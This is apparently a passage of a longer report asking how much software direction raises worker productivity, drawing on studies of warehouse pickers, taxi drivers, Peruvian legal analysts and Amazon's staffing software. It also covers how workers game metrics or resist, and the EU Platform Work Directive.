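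Later work has been less favorable to monitoring. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples, many presumably the same as in earlier work, and found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitored workers had more stress (0.11) and lower job satisfaction (−0.10), and were slightly more likely to waste resources, slack off or mistreat colleagues (0.09). Ravid's team published its final version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, in 2023, and König published another meta-analysis in 2025. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, none of the three finds a consistent benefit for performance, and all find more stress.

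These averages probably understate the effect of monitoring in a place like an Amazon warehouse. Some of the experiments behind them were very artificial. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues concluded that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects in real workplaces. Few experiments put anyone's job at risk, and a worker who could be dismissed for a slow week has a stronger reason to hurry than a student in an experiment. However, Hubbard's trucks came from real firms with real sanctions, and monitoring there also added only about 2%.

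An adviser would still need to monitor people to see the results of its instructions, but the monitoring probably wouldn't make them work much harder.

### A sense of fair treatment

The best-designed experiment on software direction measured how a belief held by workers affected their output. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, let researchers run it in 2019 in a warehouse where pickers earned an hourly wage and collected about 20 items per list. Some lists include heavier goods or longer walks, so pickers care about who gets which.

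Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, randomly divided 50 pickers into two groups for 15 days. Pickers in one group scanned a bar code and received a list that appeared to come from an algorithm. Those in the other group got their lists from a person, who was secretly following the same algorithm, according to the business school's Olin Blog (2021). The lists were equally difficult in both groups, and all the pickers then read the items off the same kind of handheld device.

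Over nearly 4,500 lists, the pickers who believed that an algorithm had assigned their work were 17.9% faster, or 15.6% faster after adjustment for their personal characteristics, the time of day and the actual workload. They also rated the assignment process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, although both groups' work was assigned in the same way. A shift of one standard deviation would move a typical worker from the middle of the range to about the 84th percentile.

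The two groups' instructions were equally good, so none of the gain can have come from better instructions, and having a superhuman planner choose the lists would not have changed it. The groups differed in how the list reached the picker and what the picker inferred from that. Bai's explanation, in Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, is that people who trust the process stop worrying about favoritism and put in more effort. Consistent with this, UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the speed gain was largest among pickers who cared most about fairness.

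The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain. It rests partly on 108 questionnaires, about two per worker. Before the experiment, pickers had taken a printed list from a pile on a table, so both methods of assignment were new to them. The human distributor may therefore have slowed one group as much as the scanner sped up the other.

The sample of fifty people is small, as the researchers caution. But the gain lasted beyond the first day, when novelty might have explained it, and a second field experiment with different warehouse workers had similar results. In online experiments, Americans who imagined themselves as pickers also judged the algorithm fairer.

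*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes research on how workers respond to AI managers as contradictory. It reports that some studies found lower motivation because people expect a machine to judge them crudely and without respect.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling ran one of the more careful recent tests, pairing 244 online workers with 244 "principals" who earned money from the workers' output. The workers had 90 seconds to drag as many as 50 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints. In some rounds they faced a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 correct sliders, depending on their group, and earned nothing if they missed it. Workers did more when the principal chose to impose the minimum, but not when an algorithm imposed it. However, workers whose principal had imposed the minimum were less likely to entrust the principal with any money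 in a later game.

The two experiments may have had different results because only one gave workers a reason to care about impartiality. Alibaba's pickers were competing for easy lists, so they benefited from an impartial distributor. Each slider worker had his own principal, who had no one else to favor. If that explanation is right, a superhuman adviser would benefit most from seeming fair where people share out burdens. It might also lose that benefit easily, because while the lists in the Alibaba experiment were equally hard for everyone, an optimal plan would often give the heaviest work to the strongest people, who might not consider that fair.

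### Percentages or multiples?

The table sets the estimates side by side. They measure different things, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Source of gain | Study | Data from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Hubbard | 1997 | About 10% more loaded miles per shift |
| Matching, mixed with fleet size, regulation and pricing | Cramer and Krueger | 2013–2015 | 38% more time or distance with a passenger (about 4% in New York, 58% in Los Angeles) |
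| Instructions | Kanazawa and colleagues | 2019 | 5% less searching, or about 3% more trips |
| Monitoring | Hubbard | 1997 | About 2%, possibly zero |
| Monitoring | Ravid and colleagues | Studies up to 2019 | Correlation of 0.11 with task performance and 0.19 with stress |
| Monitoring | Siegel and colleagues | Studies up to about 2021 | Correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress |
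| Perceived fairness | Bai and colleagues | 2019 | 16% to 18% faster picking |

All of these gains are percentages, and even several together would not double output. If a single worker could get the largest matching gain in the table, the full fairness gain and the instruction gain of Yokohama's weakest drivers, output would rise by a factor of 1.58 × 1.18 × 1.045, or about 1.95. Even that assumes software accounts for the entire gap between Uber and a Los Angeles taxi. A tenfold increase would take 19 compounded gains the size of the trucking one.

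Like better routes in a warehouse, better matching can raise output only so far in these trades. In Yokohama, eliminating all search time would multiply trips by only 2.4. American truckers reported in 1997 that about 90% of their miles were already loaded. That figure is probably too high, but it suggests that most of the time left to save was spent waiting.

These studies don't rule out the possibility that better direction could multiply output, because their software was weak by current standards and the workers already knew how to do their jobs. Taxi drivers can find passengers without an app. Good enough instructions might let someone who has never wired a transformer produce a working one, and that gain can't be expressed as a percentage because the person started from zero. The Yokohama result points in that direction, since the drivers who knew least gained most, as did the least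 experienced customer-support agents when they got help from a language model. But a 7% shorter search for passengers is a much smaller gain than being able to do a new trade, and none of the studies in the table tested whether instructions could give people that ability.

### Do the gains keep growing?

Only the trucking study covers enough years to show the gain growing over time. The first on-board computers reached the market in the late 1980s. Four or five years later Hubbard found no gain from them, but five years after that the gain was 13%. In the meantime, dispatching software had improved, for instance by showing trucks on a map instead of in lines of text, and firms had learned to use the information to match trucks with loads, not just to save drivers a stop at a pay phone. The share of trucks with advanced computers also rose from 11% to 25%. Hubbard estimated that the benefit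 for trucks still without them was probably very small.

The short trials found an immediate gain that did not grow. In Yokohama, the app helped drivers as much in the first two weeks as in the last two, with no sign that they were learning to use it better. The Alibaba experiment lasted 15 days. Distinguishing a one-time gain from a slow, continuing rise would require following the same workers for several years as the software improved, and nobody seems to have done that.

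Trucking's slow adoption may matter more than the 13% gain to a country hoping that advice will give it a decisive strategic advantage. A superhuman adviser could write better dispatching software in an afternoon, and could probably teach people to use it well. But in the 1990s, three-quarters of trucks still didn't have the hardware after it had been on the market for ten years, even though it cost only about $100 a month per truck and needed little training.

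## When do workers and managers know better than the software?

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses get instructions from software on which box to use for each parcel, which items to put in it and in what order. They depart from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identifies two causes. Sometimes the packer had a better solution because they had information missing from the software's data. At other times the packer found the instruction too hard to follow exactly, or not worth the trouble.

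An employer needs to know why packers depart from the software's instructions. If they know more than the software, forcing them to obey makes the packing worse. If the instructions are too fiddly, obedience might help, but so might easier instructions.

### Larger boxes at Alibaba

Packing software usually searches for the box that leaves the least empty space. It relies on each item's recorded size, but the packer can handle the item itself. She might feel that a padded jacket will squash flat, or see that a bottle needs wrapping that the software left out. When packers depart from the software's choice for reasons like these, Sun and colleagues call the departures "information deviations". They are a small example of people using local knowledge, the facts known to people on the spot but missing from the software's data.

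"Complexity deviations" happen when the software's plan would work but the packer doesn't carry it out. They can occur when an order has many items or oddly shaped ones (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*). A very tight plan may succeed only if every item goes in the right way round and in the right order. A packer who tries once and fails will probably switch to a bigger box, losing the time she spent on the small one.

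Overall, packers' departures from the software's choice of box made packing slower. The packers may still have been right to depart in most cases, because a badly chosen box takes extra time whether the packer struggles with it or replaces it.

At Alibaba, Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and had the software prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start. They tested the change over two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, and randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

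The saving over the whole warehouse was much smaller. Workers switched boxes for 29.5% of the targeted packages but departed from instructions for only 5.8% of all packages, so the targeted packages were at most about a fifth of the total. A 4.5% saving on those packages is therefore at most about 1% overall. That is still worthwhile at Alibaba's size. Miller estimates it at more than $2.6 million a year, with the time saved outweighing the cost of bigger boxes.

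The new plans wasted cardboard and space, but they worked better in practice because people could carry them out. A superhuman adviser would have to make the same allowance for the people following its advice. It could also show packers how to turn an awkward item so that it fits, which Alibaba's software didn't do. That might help packers who couldn't follow the plan, but it would do less for those who could follow it but thought a tight fit wasn't worth the effort.

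### Hard cases in Peru

Packing is simple enough that a better program can incorporate much of what the worker knows. Legal work is harder to reduce to data, and in Peru software did worse than the managers it replaced.

OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, brings cases against firms that break environmental rules. It must drop any case it hasn't finished within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve with an extension. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary legal analysts to help clear it. Team leaders had traditionally assigned the cases, often giving some analysts far more than others. The agency built an algorithm to assign them instead. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that tested the algorithm.

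The algorithm randomly divided the cases in each economic sector, such as mining or fishing, as evenly as possible among the analysts. It then calculated which cases each analyst had time for and drew up a schedule. It did this 100 times, and the agency used the schedule with the most cases projected to be finished by 31 December. The algorithm accounted for each case's complexity and expiry date, but not for the analysts' individual strengths. It could hardly have done so for 34 of them, because the agency ran the program before hiring them.

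In the experiment, the algorithm assigned 833 cases to 56 analysts, and managers assigned 572 cases from the same pool to another 39. By the end of the year, the analysts had finished 44.1% of the manager-assigned cases and 37.8% of the algorithm-assigned ones. After adjustment for differences among the cases and analysts, automatic assignment lowered timely completion by 5 percentage points. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no sign that it changed the quality of the work, as measured by fines and appeals.

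The result is tentative because it rests on only 95 analysts. If automatic assignment had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The comparison may also overstate how well managers assign cases, because they had to place cases with 39 analysts instead of the whole staff and so could think longer about each assignment.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the fall to the algorithm's failure to match complex cases with experienced analysts, as managers had tended to do. When managers assigned cases, those given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to less experienced analysts. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Consistent with this explanation, automatic assignment lowered timely completion by less than 1 point for simple cases and by more than 9 for complex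 ones, although the difference between those two effects is imprecisely estimated.

However, experienced analysts were no more likely than others to finish a case on time once the researchers had accounted for other differences, which fits this explanation less well. Either the managers were matching on something that years of experience measure only roughly, or losing that match explains less of the fall than it seems to.

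Some of what the managers used was already in the agency's records, which covered each current analyst's experience and each case's complexity. A slightly better program would have combined the two. But the team leaders also knew from daily contact who wrote well and who stayed reliable under a deadline, which no database recorded. A superhuman adviser would combine the existing records immediately, and it could probably learn much of the rest by reading the analysts' past drafts or asking the team leaders, if they had time and were willing to answer candidly. Until the agency hired the other 34 people, the adviser would have known as little about them as anyone else.

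The same program also suggested a completion date for every case. The researchers randomly showed these dates for some cases and hid them for others. Showing a date raised timely completion by about 4 points overall. The gain was between 5 and 6 points for cases that managers had assigned, but only about half a point for cases on the algorithm's lists. Some of the gain may come from analysts doing the cases with dates first and leaving the others, rather than from doing more work.

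The experiment doesn't quite show that software helps when it gives advice and hurts when its decisions are binding, because the binding part of the program matched cases to people, while the advisory part set dates, which is a different and easier job. It also didn't test letting managers see the algorithm's proposed list and change it, which Ferreira and Cermeño León name as a question for future research. They cite earlier work on tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India in which taking choices away from officials also lowered performance, so the result in Peru is probably not specific to one agency.

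### People who override and are wrong

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found the opposite in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where software recommended which products to stock and merchants could override it. The overrides lowered profit by almost 6% overall. They helped with products whose sales were still growing but did harm with established ones. This may be because merchants' knowledge is most useful when the software has few past sales to learn from.

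*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared an algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions on bail, which determine whether a defendant can go free until trial. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of them chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking recent events.

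The judges who overrode badly presumably also thought they knew better, so people's belief that they know better is poor evidence that they do. An organization that wants to keep the useful overrides has to find out who is making them.

Another approach is to collect what people know before the software makes its recommendation. Kohei Kawaguchi (2021), who is not the Kawaguchi of the Yokohama taxi study, tried this with a drinks vending machine company where the workers who fill the machines also choose which drinks to stock. An algorithm advised them, and they were more willing to follow its advice when it took their own sales forecasts into account. The forecasts may add information, and the workers may also prefer advice they helped shape. That preference could be useful for software that depends on people to act on its advice, even when the forecasts add very little information.

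### When a departure pays

Whether an employer should allow departures depends on how often people are right when they depart, and on what is at stake each time. Let *h* be the share of departures in which the person is right, *g* the average gain when the person is right, and *l* the average loss when the person is wrong. Allowing departures pays when

*h* × *g* > (1 − *h*) × *l*

which is the same as

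*h* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose a packer saves 20 seconds by rightly changing the box the software chose, and wastes 10 by wrongly changing it. Changes then save time overall if more than 10 / (20 + 10), or one third, of them are right. If packers are right in 40 changes out of 100, they save 40 × 20 = 800 seconds and waste 60 × 10 = 600. The company saves 200 seconds overall, even though most of the changes are wrong.

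How often people must be right to justify overriding the software depends heavily on the stakes. If wrongly departing from an instruction wastes ten minutes instead of ten seconds, they have to be right 97% of the time. If following a bad instruction would do a lot of harm, they hardly need to be right at all. A Japanese union official complained that Amazon's delivery routes often fail to account for rivers, train tracks and roads too narrow for the vehicle, according to The Independent's *Amazon’s AI is sending delivery drivers on ‘impossible’ routes, workers say*. A driver who reaches a river with no bridge should ignore the route, and any sensible employer would allow it.

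The share *h* covers only the cases in which the person overrides the software. Someone whose judgement is worse than the software's overall can still clear the threshold by stepping in only when she sees something unusual. This is also why the judges did so badly. If a program is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, anyone who overrides it at random will be right in only 20% of those overrides, because the program was right in the rest.

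The problem gets worse as software improves. If a superhuman adviser were right 99% of the time, random overrides would be right 1% of the time. For one third of overrides to be right, people would have to pick out instructions that were 33 times as likely as the average one to be wrong. They could easily do that when they saw a locked gate or a missing bridge, but probably not when a plan just looked odd, especially if good plans often looked odd. The gains from allowing overrides would then come from a few plain facts that the adviser had missed, and people could report most of those to it instead.

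All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a gain. They probably didn't in a trial that Kyung's *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* describes. Kyung's team worked with a large union of delivery riders in Asia and recruited members who used a food-delivery app with 60% of the market. The team randomly divided them into three groups. In the first, an algorithm assigned each order to a particular rider. In the second, riders chose from a list that the algorithm recommended. In the third, riders worked without the algorithm.

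Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those who had no choice, but they made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also reported feeling more skilled and more independent than either of the other groups. Kyung suggests that the platform could benefit too. It might benefit if contented riders stay longer, but its customers waited longer for their food.

The riders may have known which restaurants were slow and which streets were steep, or they may just have picked the orders that suited them. Either would raise their profit. Most of these choices were right for the riders, but many were wrong for a platform that sells fast delivery, so the value of *h* could differ greatly depending on whose goals are used to measure it. A more capable adviser could supply the facts about restaurants and streets, but it could not make the platform and the riders want the same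 thing. The platform could, however, pay riders to take the orders they would otherwise avoid.

### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon has been trying for more than a decade to have software decide how many people should work at each warehouse station, and has run into all of these problems.

Amazon managers used to decide where to assign workers using a spreadsheet and their instincts. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that, from about 2014, the company flew its best spreadsheet users to Seattle to work with engineers, who turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. The early version sometimes recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

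In the spring of 2019, Amazon executives told the managers of a large warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, to rely on AutoFlow, software that updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could still step in if something went wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department there, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He was sure his team could do better than the software, and at first he seems to have been right. AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and back again a couple of hours later. AutoFlow improved with time, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, and Amazon moved troubleshooting from each warehouse to an office in Arizona that could watch several at once.

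Seven years later, Amazon was testing newer staffing software, and managers were resisting it. In 2026, Business Insider obtained internal documents and chat messages about the tests. One program, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed stations to busier ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year, but Amazon calls those figures inaccurate and hypothetical.

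*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, recounts Business Insider's findings that some Amazon managers ignored the software's recommendations and some repeatedly asked engineers to switch the controls off. Soon after Amazon first tried enforcing the software's decisions, one manager wrote asking for it to be turned off at once and promising to explain later. A product manager suspended the enforcement within minutes.

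Many of the managers' reasons were claims to local knowledge. They complained that the software cut staff after a brief dip in packages, pulled people away from urgent work, and left packages circling the building when workers should have dealt with them the first time. Suppose moving a worker to another station and back takes ten minutes of walking and logging in. The move is worthwhile if the dip lasts an hour, but it wastes more time than it saves if the dip lasts five minutes because a truck is late. A manager who has just spoken to the driver knows which case applies. AutoFlow had drawn the same complaint in 2019.

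Another manager asked whether the software understood that a six-foot-three man was far better at "chasing" than a 67-year-old woman under five feet tall. Better software could deal with at least part of that objection. Amazon already records how fast each person works at many tasks, so it could predict who will be quick at a job without knowing anyone's height.

Managers also departed from the software's instructions for reasons that had little to do with knowledge. Some wanted to keep extra people in their own area to protect its output. According to IT之家, Amazon's documents also describe overstaffing, edits to time records that hid hours, and the use of loopholes in the system, practices that verge on deliberate gaming. Keeping two spare workers can make it a little easier for a manager to meet her own department's targets while leaving another department short-staffed and the building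 worse off overall.

Amazon shares the blame for that. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) points out that it is hard to get managers to trust software with decisions when the managers are held accountable for the results. A manager who follows a bad recommendation and misses her target can expect to be criticized, but if she overrides a good one and hits the target with too many staff, perhaps nobody will notice.

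In one document, Amazon concluded from the overrides that optimized recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. The company planned to track overrides, then limit how far managers could depart from the software, and wrote in a planning document that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". One of its measures of success for that year was fewer manual interventions.

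Amazon says the premise of the story is wrong. It describes the software as a pilot at a small number of American warehouses, meant to give managers better information, and says managers still make the final staffing decisions. It says that the messages came from a channel with only a few managers, set up to collect criticism during the pilot, and that the quotations about enforcement came from an early planning document. It also says the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

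Much of that is plausible. The messages came from a channel for complaints, so they don't show how many managers were unhappy. The company's assurance that managers make the final decision is harder to reconcile with a plan to limit that decision, although companies do drop early plans. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon still intended to introduce stricter controls.

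### Why overriding stops the software from being tested

Amazon also argues in its documents that nobody can measure how accurate the algorithm is without enforcement, which is a better argument for enforcement than impatience with managers. When a manager overrides a recommendation, Amazon sees how the manager's plan turned out but not how the software's plan would have done.

Overrides distort the measurement because managers make them when they expect trouble. Random overrides would only slow the measurement down. Suppose the software proposes 100 hourly staffing plans, of which 80 are good. If managers override 15 good plans and 15 bad ones, they follow the remaining 70, of which 65 are good and 5 are bad.

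| | Good plans | Bad plans | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 hours | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 70 hours when managers followed the software | 65 | 5 | 93% |
| 30 hours when managers overrode it | 15 | 15 | 50% |

Amazon can observe results only for the 70 hours, so the software looks 93% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. The engineers also see only 5 of its 20 mistakes and can't learn from the other 15. The managers are right in half of their overrides, above the one-third threshold in the packing example, but they can't prove it, so each side can keep believing that it knows better.

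Bail decisions have the same difficulty. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to address this.

Making everyone obey the software for a while, as Amazon did with AutoFlow, produces the missing data, but it also means carrying out bad plans on purpose. That is acceptable in a warehouse, where a bad hour means idle workers and late parcels and there is another chance the next hour, but it would be reckless to test an adviser's plan for a dam this way.

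Permanent enforcement creates the opposite problem, because nobody can measure how often managers would have been right to override the software. A drop in manual interventions will then look like success even if the software hasn't improved. Enforcing a random share of the recommendations would avoid both problems. Each time a manager wanted to override, she would record her own plan, and the system would choose at random between her plan and the software's. After a few hundred cases, Amazon would have reasonable estimates of *h*, *g* and *l*, perhaps separately for each kind of decision, and could let managers override where overriding gives better results on average.

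## How do workers resist, alone and together?

A worker can accept that an instruction is right and still resist it. A picker may agree that the shortest route passes shelf 40 before shelf 90, but object to how fast she has to walk it, her pay or the scanner that times each stop. Better planning would fix a bad route, but it doesn't address these objections, and it may make things worse by filling the pauses in which she used to rest.

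Amazon's warehouse workers seem to object mainly to the terms of their work, while the managers who overrode the company's staffing software often objected to its instructions. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) describes internal Amazon documents that became public through a labor case in British Columbia. Using data from 2024, the company gave warehouses a "Labor Continuity Score" from 100 to 900, with low scores for the sites where it expected the most trouble. It also recorded what workers at each site complained about.

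Press singles out five warehouses where Amazon thought workers might organize next. Workers at one of them, in Riverside, California, complained about the rates for stowing and picking. Workers at the other four complained about favoritism, shifts and attendance, the women's restrooms, and the noise and music. In 60% of Amazon's North American regions, the top complaint was about treatment by process assistants, the hourly workers who help supervise the rest. None of the complaints Press lists is about software sending people to the wrong shelf.

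*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) sorts employers' uses of algorithms into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. It calls individual and collective resistance to all three "algoactivism". A superhuman adviser would leave evaluation and discipline to some human institution, and most of the complaints at Amazon are about the institution that does the evaluating and disciplining.

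### Gaming the numbers

*Fulfillment of the Work Games*, by EunJeong Cheon and Ingrid Erickson, describes in detail how individual warehouse workers resist. Cheon studied Amazon workers for two years without access to the warehouses. She read three worker-run online forums, spending at least 20 hours a week on them in the busiest periods, and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. Many others turned her down, often because they had signed confidentiality agreements or suspected that she worked for Amazon.

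The workers described various methods they call "tricks". For example, pickers dislike lists whose items are far apart, because the walking lowers their rate. When some pickers get such a list, they log out of the scanner, wait about five minutes for the system to give the list to someone else, then log back in and probably get a better one.

Suppose the scattered list takes 30 minutes and an ordinary one takes 20. If two pickers take one each, they spend 50 minutes in total. If one of them waits five minutes for the ordinary list and leaves the scattered one to her colleague, they spend 55. She finishes five minutes sooner than if she had taken the scattered list, but her colleague gets the long walk and the warehouse loses five minutes of working time.

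Other tricks may save time. A stower, who puts goods on the shelves, is supposed to scan a book, shelve it, scan the shelf and repeat this for each copy. One stower with ten copies of the same book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelves the whole pile. This lowers his recorded time per item, and probably the real time too, since he reaches into the shelf once instead of ten times. But if he miscounts, the stock record will be wrong and a picker may later search for a book that isn't there.

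One picker used the printer on her cart to print the barcodes for shelves and items so she could scan them where she stood. She said that without such tricks, pickers would keep making the same trips "just because that's what the computer tells them to do".

Workers also use tricks to rest. One interviewee said a gap of two or three minutes between scans could attract attention, so he and a friend at a nearby station would stow an item for each other to reset the timer. The favor took about 30 seconds. Pickers going to the restroom could leave a menu open on the screen, which stopped the time since their last scan from counting.

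Cheon and Erickson did not measure how much the tricks reduced output, but the reduction was probably small. A picker who logged out for five minutes once in a ten-hour shift would lose less than 1% of her working time, and the stower with the books may have increased output.

The damage to the data could be more serious. When a picker scans a printed barcode, the system records her at a shelf she may not have visited, and anyone who plans from those records will underestimate how long the work takes. An adviser that plans its next step from workers' reports would have the same problem. It could probably detect many false scans from their timing, but workers can invent new tricks, and Cheon and Erickson suspected that their interviewees kept some to themselves.

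### Tricks as a form of consent

Cheon and Erickson argue that many of the workers' tricks help keep the system going. They borrow the idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where machine operators earned a bonus for exceeding a quota. The operators improvised tools and sped up their machines to beat the quota, a game they called "making out". Burawoy found himself working hard to win, although nobody forced him and the extra money didn't fully explain it. He concluded that by playing the game, workers accepted its rules and produced more for the company.

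An Amazon stower who fakes a faster scan still accepts that scan speed is what counts. His trick improves his number without changing how the company uses it. Cheon and Erickson therefore call some tricks "consent-resistance", active or passive, and put resistance without consent in a separate category. They thought Amazon was unlikely to act on the tricks they published, because most of these served the company's interest in high rates.

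The theory fits some tricks better than others. For example, Amazon gains nothing obvious when two friends cover for each other's rests. Motives also differ, since Burawoy's operators were playing for a bonus, while Amazon's workers are often trying to avoid a warning. Someone who fakes scans because she fears dismissal isn't consenting in any ordinary sense. Researchers could try to tell consent from fear by checking whether people keep playing once they are safely above the minimum. The stower with the books was proud of his trick, but we can't judge how common such pride is from 16 people recruited from forums where workers trade tips.

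If Cheon and Erickson are right even about some workers, closing every loophole could be a mistake. Workers who can win small victories over a system may put up with it for longer, and losing those few minutes does little harm. An adviser that removed all slack from the day would save the minutes but might face more organized opposition.

Cheon and Erickson found little collective action in Amazon's warehouses. Workers seldom swapped tips in person because the pace was high and the workstations were isolated, so they learned from the forums. Scoring workers individually may also encourage them to develop tricks on their own, and Amazon works hard to prevent unions. Workers can still cooperate when their work is directed by scanners, though. Cheon and Erickson cite Craig Gent's study of food distribution work, in which a small group of workers understood one another well enough to coordinate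 slowdowns.

### Refusing jobs and logging off together

Ride-hailing drivers and many couriers can legally turn down work, so they have less need for tricks. A driver who declines a short trip to a distant suburb is disputing the price, not whether she is the nearest car. Each refusal delays the passenger by a few seconds, or much longer if no other driver wants the trip. In Kyung's trial, deliveries were slower when couriers could choose their orders, which gives some idea of how much selective acceptance can slow a platform's service.

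Drivers don't know exactly how the software sets prices or assigns trips, which makes it hard to know what to refuse. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson studied Uber drivers and described how the drivers tried to guess how the system worked. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, the drivers developed stories and myths to fill the gaps in what they knew. Möhlmann and Zalmanson also found that drivers used an online forum to arrange to log off together, so that the software would register a shortage of cars and raise the fare.

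The Washington television station WJLA reported in 2019 that drivers at Reagan National Airport were going offline together several times a night, for a minute or two at a time, to raise fares. An airport suits the tactic because the drivers wait in the same parking lot and can see who is taking part. Suppose 20 of them are waiting for a planeload of passengers, and a trip that normally pays $20 will pay $30 if they all go offline for two minutes. Each driver then earns an extra $10 for a short wait. If several stay online, however, the software still has cars to send and the fare may not rise. Such an agreement would be much harder to keep across a whole city, where drivers can't watch one another and others arrive as soon as the fare goes up.

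Drivers lose little working time by logging off. A driver who did so for two minutes three times in an eight-hour shift would lose 6 of 480 minutes, just over 1%, and might have spent them waiting anyway. Some passengers would give up and take the train, and the false shortage might draw cars away from places with a real one. Neither account estimated these losses. The tactic mostly moves money from passengers to drivers.

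Better software could easily detect 20 phones going offline together in one parking lot and hold the fare steady. But the drivers would still think $20 was too little. They could refuse the trips one by one or go home, and better detection would not get them back on the road.

### Strikes and union drives

Since complaining about rates, workers at the Riverside warehouse have walked out three times, most recently on 2 September 2026. In July 2024, more than 100 workers at Amazon's air hub in San Bernardino, also in California, walked out over what the Teamsters union called retaliation for organizing.

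Press gives no figure for the output lost in these walkouts. The damage depends on which jobs the workers do as well as how many walk out. One hundred people make up about 1/8,000 of Amazon's frontline workforce in the United States, so losing them for a shift would hardly affect the company's totals. A walkout of that size at an ordinary warehouse delays the orders in that building, but if the workers load aircraft, parcels from many warehouses may miss their flights.

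A large employer can limit the power of any one group of workers by moving work between sites. The union Unifor was organizing an Amazon warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, and applied to represent its workers in the spring of 2024. The province's labor board later found that Amazon responded by trying to hire more people, which would dilute the union's support. To give the new staff work, managers discussed sending another 400,000 items through the building, which they estimated would support 50 hires. Amazon could presumably send orders away from a warehouse on strike just as easily.

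This defense depends on having spare workers and buildings. A government that used a superhuman adviser to direct most of its industrial workforce would have few of either. If the only people who could assemble a certain turbine stopped work, the government could not hire 50 others to outvote them or move the work to another building. Strikes at Amazon are therefore a poor guide to how much a strike could hurt such a government, and probably lead us to underestimate it.

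### When resistance becomes a rule

Workers who win better terms through a strike usually get them only for their own workplace, while a law can extend them to a whole trade. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in October 2024, does this for the about 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws through which the directive mainly takes effect.

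Under the directive's main provision, a worker is presumed to be an employee if a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). This matters because employees have rights, such as paid leave, that freelancers usually lack.

The directive also requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers can have a person review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state and from using personal data to predict whether they will organize.

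Software can still choose which courier gets which order. The rules put few limits on direction but restrict evaluation and discipline, which draw most of the complaints.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the EU directive protecting platform workers, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A day earlier, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed the same countries except Lithuania. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Unions warn that some countries plan to use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labor law,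 according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) see a further problem in German food delivery, where platforms use subcontractors. A subcontractor may then be a rider's formal employer while the platform's app still directs the work. Bronowicka and Kocher favor a ban on subcontracted labor, which would make the platform the employer.

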